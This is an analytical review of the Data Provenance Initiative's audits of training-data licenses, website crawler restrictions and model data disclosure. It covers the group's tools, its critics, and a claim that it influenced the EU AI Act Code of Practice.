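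Most licenses require credit, and in those cases attribution does overlap with informed use. Mahari and colleagues put the share of such licenses at 85% in their text and 73% beside a chart, without explaining the difference. By either figure, a developer who trains on hundreds of datasets but cites only the collection will often fail to meet the license terms.

Practitioners told the group that, besides the license, they consider how many other developers already use a dataset, though this is not a legal test. Presumably a company feels safer using data that its competitors use too.

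Some members later made larger claims for provenance. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024), in *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken*, argued that artists, writers and scholars need it as much as developers do. They called for a single standard for documenting training data, which regulators would enforce for major developers. They expected this standard to help creators give consent, check that they receive credit, and seek payment. This is plausible for credit but less so for consent, because a provenance record can show novelists that their book is in the training data, but they still need a legal right or a cooperative company to do anything about it.

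### Information without legal advice

The Initiative tells developers what a license says and leaves them to decide what to do. Mahari and colleagues give several reasons for this. The United States has fair use, while the European Union instead has an exception for data mining. A single project may scrape data in one country, train a model in another and have customers in a third. Some legal tests are subjective. US courts, for example, may ask whether an ordinary person would find two works similar. Companies also differ in how much risk they will accept, so a verdict of "safe" would be wrong for some of them.

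The disclaimer of legal advice follows from this. It probably also protects the volunteers from developers who rely on a mistaken label, though Mahari and colleagues do not give that as a reason.

Still, the group sometimes goes beyond information and comes close to giving advice. Mahari and colleagues suggest that developers can often treat a dataset with no license as open to commercial use, because its makers imposed no conditions. This is doubtful because, by their own account, copyright arises automatically, so a developer without a license would normally need an exception such as fair use, and they doubt that fair use covers data made for training. They say the answer may depend on the country and the developer's tolerance for risk. A cautious developer would do better to read "Unspecified" as leaving open whether commercial use is allowed.

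### The Explorer and the Data Provenance Cards

GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code, a site that linked research papers to code and data, listed no license for 69% to 72% of the 1,858 datasets in the first audit. Mahari and colleagues checked the datasets by hand and reduced the share without a known license to 31%. They labeled 46% of the datasets as open to commercial use and the rest as non-commercial or academic-only.

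The Initiative's clearest contribution to informed use is the Explorer's license filter. A developer can set it to show only commercially usable data and get far more results than the hosting sites' own labels would support. However, a developer who followed the licenses had to do without much of the newest and most varied material. Datasets with non-commercial or academic-only licenses covered 3.4 types of task on average, against 1.7 for the commercial ones. The restricted datasets also made up 61% of the datasets released in 2023, compared with an average of 20% in earlier years.

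The Data Provenance Cards support attribution. A developer selects datasets, and the software writes a file that lists their creators, sources and licenses, with links to the original papers and a summary of the languages and tasks. Mahari and colleagues call this "symbolic attribution" because the card points to each dataset's documentation instead of reproducing it. Someone who later combines two collections can join their cards end to end. Ordinary datasheets are harder to combine because people write each one for a single dataset and expect others to read it in full.

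A card makes it easier to credit people, but developers can still choose not to publish it. It also credits some people better than others. The "Creators" field records the institutions of a dataset's authors, such as a university or company, so it would leave out the crowdworkers who wrote SQuAD's questions.

*The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a large collection of public domain and openly licensed text, used the audit's metadata to find finetuning datasets it could include. Its list contains many parts of CommitPackFT, the code collection, under permissive software licenses.

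It is unclear whether anyone still maintains the Explorer. In December 2026 the MIT Media Lab still listed "Data Provenance Explorers" among the project's tools, but gave no date or maintainer. Most of the MIT team has left the lab, and the download counts in the first audit are from September 2023. Dataset makers can change their licenses, so a developer should check an old label against the current license before relying on it.

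### From licenses to website owners' consent

The group had previously studied dataset licenses, which express the wishes of the people who compiled the data. Its July 2024 audit, *Consent in Crisis*, examined the wishes of the websites the data came from. Longpre and colleagues tracked the robots.txt files and terms of service of 14,000 web domains month by month from January 2016 to April 2024. These domains had supplied text to three large training corpora, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma.

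Sites with full restrictions supplied about 1% of the text in these corpora in mid-2023 and 5% to 7% by April 2024. Among the largest sites, the share rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year. Longpre and colleagues counted a site as restricted if it blocked at least one of the AI developers or web archives they tracked, so a site that blocked only OpenAI counted even though Meta could still collect its text. The figures show how quickly site owners began to object, but they overstate how much text any one developer lost.

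The Initiative's figures are also more than two years old. In *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) checked the million most visited websites in September 2025 and found that 10.6% fully blocked GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, as did 25.2% of the top thousand. These are shares of websites, while the Initiative's figures are shares of text, so the two cannot be compared to show a trend. For the same reason, the website counts cannot test Longpre and colleagues' forecast that another 2% to 4% of the text would become restricted by April 2025.

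Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found some evidence on a related warning, that restrictions would make training data worse. They compared the 2020 and 2025 releases of FineWeb, a widely used web corpus. The share of text from news outlets rated highly for factual reporting fell from 0.46% to 0.26%, but the share that scored well for educational quality rose slightly, from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since. The warning therefore seems reasonable for news but unproven for the corpus as a whole.

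A more basic difficulty is that robots.txt may not show consent at all. Longpre and colleagues wanted to measure "website administrators' intentions". Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, examined 3.4 million Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German sites in October 2026 to find out who had written each opt-out from AI training. Defaults set by website platforms and hosting companies accounted for 78% of the Czech opt-outs and at least 15% in every other country. When a company turned the opt-out on by default, 60% to 95% of its customers' sites had it, but at most 2.1% of customers turned it on when they had to do so themselves. Site owners may therefore be refusing or permitting AI training without knowing it.

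This probably matters less for the Initiative's most striking numbers, which concern large sites with professional staff, than for its random sample of ordinary sites. Lawenda also found that domain lists drawn from Common Crawl, the public web archive behind all three corpora, missed about a third of Slovak opt-outs because sites that block its crawler drop off the lists. This should affect the Initiative's sample less, since its corpora date from before the surge in blocking.

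Other researchers have worked on data owners' consent in areas the Initiative did not cover. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) studies CommonPool, a set of images and captions taken from Common Crawl. Although Common Crawl obeys robots.txt, 353,000 of the sites' robots.txt files named its crawler. The researchers suspect that many owners withdrew consent after Common Crawl had already copied their pages. *terms.txt* (2026) proposes a new system of consent and payment, and uses the Initiative's figures to support its argument that robots.txt cannot serve as a license.

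### Speech, video and models

In December 2024 Longpre and colleagues added 95 speech datasets and 104 video datasets, and doubled the number of text datasets to 3,717. Their first audit, in 2023, had labeled each dataset by its own license alone. They corrected this weakness by also checking the terms of the original sources. For example, researchers might release video clips under a permissive license even though the site that hosted the clips restricts their reuse.

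Fewer than 33% of the datasets had restrictive licenses, but over 80% of the content came from sources with non-commercial restrictions. These figures somewhat overstate the difference, because the first counts datasets and the second counts words or hours, which gives a few huge datasets a lot of weight. A fairer measure is the share of content whose license did not match the source's terms, which was more than 55%. That is still high enough to make a "commercial" label much less reassuring than it seemed in 2023.

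Longpre and colleagues also measured who makes the data. Organizations in Africa and South America accounted for less than 0.2% of the content in each medium, and the relative balance between regions had not significantly improved in a decade. This is transparency in the sense of knowing what is in the data, and it has little to do with licenses.

In the late 2025 study, Longpre and colleagues moved from data to finished models and analyzed downloads of 851,000 of them from Hugging Face. Models whose makers disclosed training data that others could obtain made up 79.3% of downloads in 2022 and 39% in 2025.

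The figure counts downloads, so it changes when users switch to a different kind of model as well as when developers disclose less. Before late 2022, about three quarters of downloads were of models that classify text and images or turn them into numbers for comparison. Users later moved toward models that generate text, pictures and video. The decline shows that the typical download now comes with much less information about its training data, which is the problem the Initiative began with, but it does not show that developers became twice as secretive.

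The download records end in August 2025. The study appears to be the Initiative's most recent paper, and no 2026 work under its name has been found, though members may have published elsewhere.

### A widening aim, then a new subject

Up to the end of 2024, the Initiative's work seems to pursue one aim that widened as each step addressed a gap in the one before. The group began with dataset licenses and found them unreliable. It then studied the websites that supply the text, and later combined licenses and source terms in a single audit.

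The 2025 study fits the Initiative's stated aims less easily. It is mainly about which companies and countries dominate the market for open models, including the decline of Google, Meta and OpenAI and the rise of Chinese developers. Training data is one result among several. Attribution has received much less attention since the Data Provenance Cards. The four papers share a method, the hand-checked audit of a very large collection, more than they share a purpose, and transparency is the only aim common to all four.

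### An objection from archival studies

An archival scholar has criticized the Initiative's version of provenance as too narrow. Archivists, who have worked with the idea since the nineteenth century, once used it mainly to keep the records of a single creator together and in order. Many now take it to include everyone who shaped a record, and the circumstances in which they did so.

The fur trader Johann Steinbruck wrote a journal on birchbark in 1802 and 1803. A narrow account of its provenance would cover Steinbruck and perhaps his employer, the North West Company. A fuller account would also cover the Aboriginal communities who wrote on birchbark, the family that kept the journal, and the editors and translators who turned it into a book.

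According to the critic, the Initiative gives the narrow account, tracing data back to whoever holds the rights because it worries mainly about lawsuits. It hardly mentions the people who label the data or whom the data describes. The critic also doubts that a documentation standard would solve much by itself, because someone has to interpret where data came from and what is missing from it. The critic would like trained "data archivists" to do this work.

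This criticism is partly unfair. When a dataset had several creators and sources, the first audit recorded them, so the group was not looking for a single owner. Longpre and colleagues also discuss bias, and communities that may not want a facial recognition system to include them. They concede that a provenance standard would not address AI's risks directly.

The criticism of how the Initiative treats creators is right, and it also applies to *Consent in Crisis*. A robots.txt file records the wishes of whoever runs a website. On a forum, the people who wrote the posts may want something else, which the audit cannot record. The objection about labor is also fair, because the Initiative does not name its own paid annotators. No member of the Initiative seems to have published a reply.

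The disagreement is partly about what the work should do. A company lawyer who must quickly clear 200 datasets has little use for a social history of each one, but a historian or a community that appears in the data may need exactly that. The Initiative built its tools for users like the lawyer, and the critic's case is strongest against the Initiative's broader claims about ethics and creators' rights.

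### The claim of influence on EU rules

Longpre's contributor biography at Tech Policy Press, an online publication, claims that Longpre's research "directly influenced the EU AI Act Code of Practice". The Code is a set of voluntary commitments that helps AI developers show they are complying with the Act. The biography does not specify which research influenced the Code, or how.

*Consent in Crisis* argues that robots.txt is too crude to be the only protocol for refusing crawlers, and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI fits that argument. Measure 1.3 of the Code covers website owners' refusals and names robots.txt as a protocol for crawlers to follow, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published*. SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights* (2025) adds that signatories must also respect other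 suitable machine-readable signals.

However, the drafters could easily have arrived at the same measure without the Initiative. EU copyright law already let owners refuse data mining by machine-readable means, usually robots.txt. IAPP's *The EU AI Act and copyrights compliance* reports that nearly 1,000 stakeholders were involved by the third draft, in March 2025, which already contained the robots.txt commitment.

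The claimed influence may have nothing to do with training data. The MIT Media Lab lists a paper by Longpre and others on a "safe harbor" to protect outside researchers who test AI systems, and the biography mentions an open letter on the same subject. Influence through that work would be to Longpre's credit, but it would be little evidence that the Initiative's audits had an effect. A citation in the drafting papers or a statement from one of the drafters could settle the matter. Without one, the claim is plausible but rests on the biography alone.
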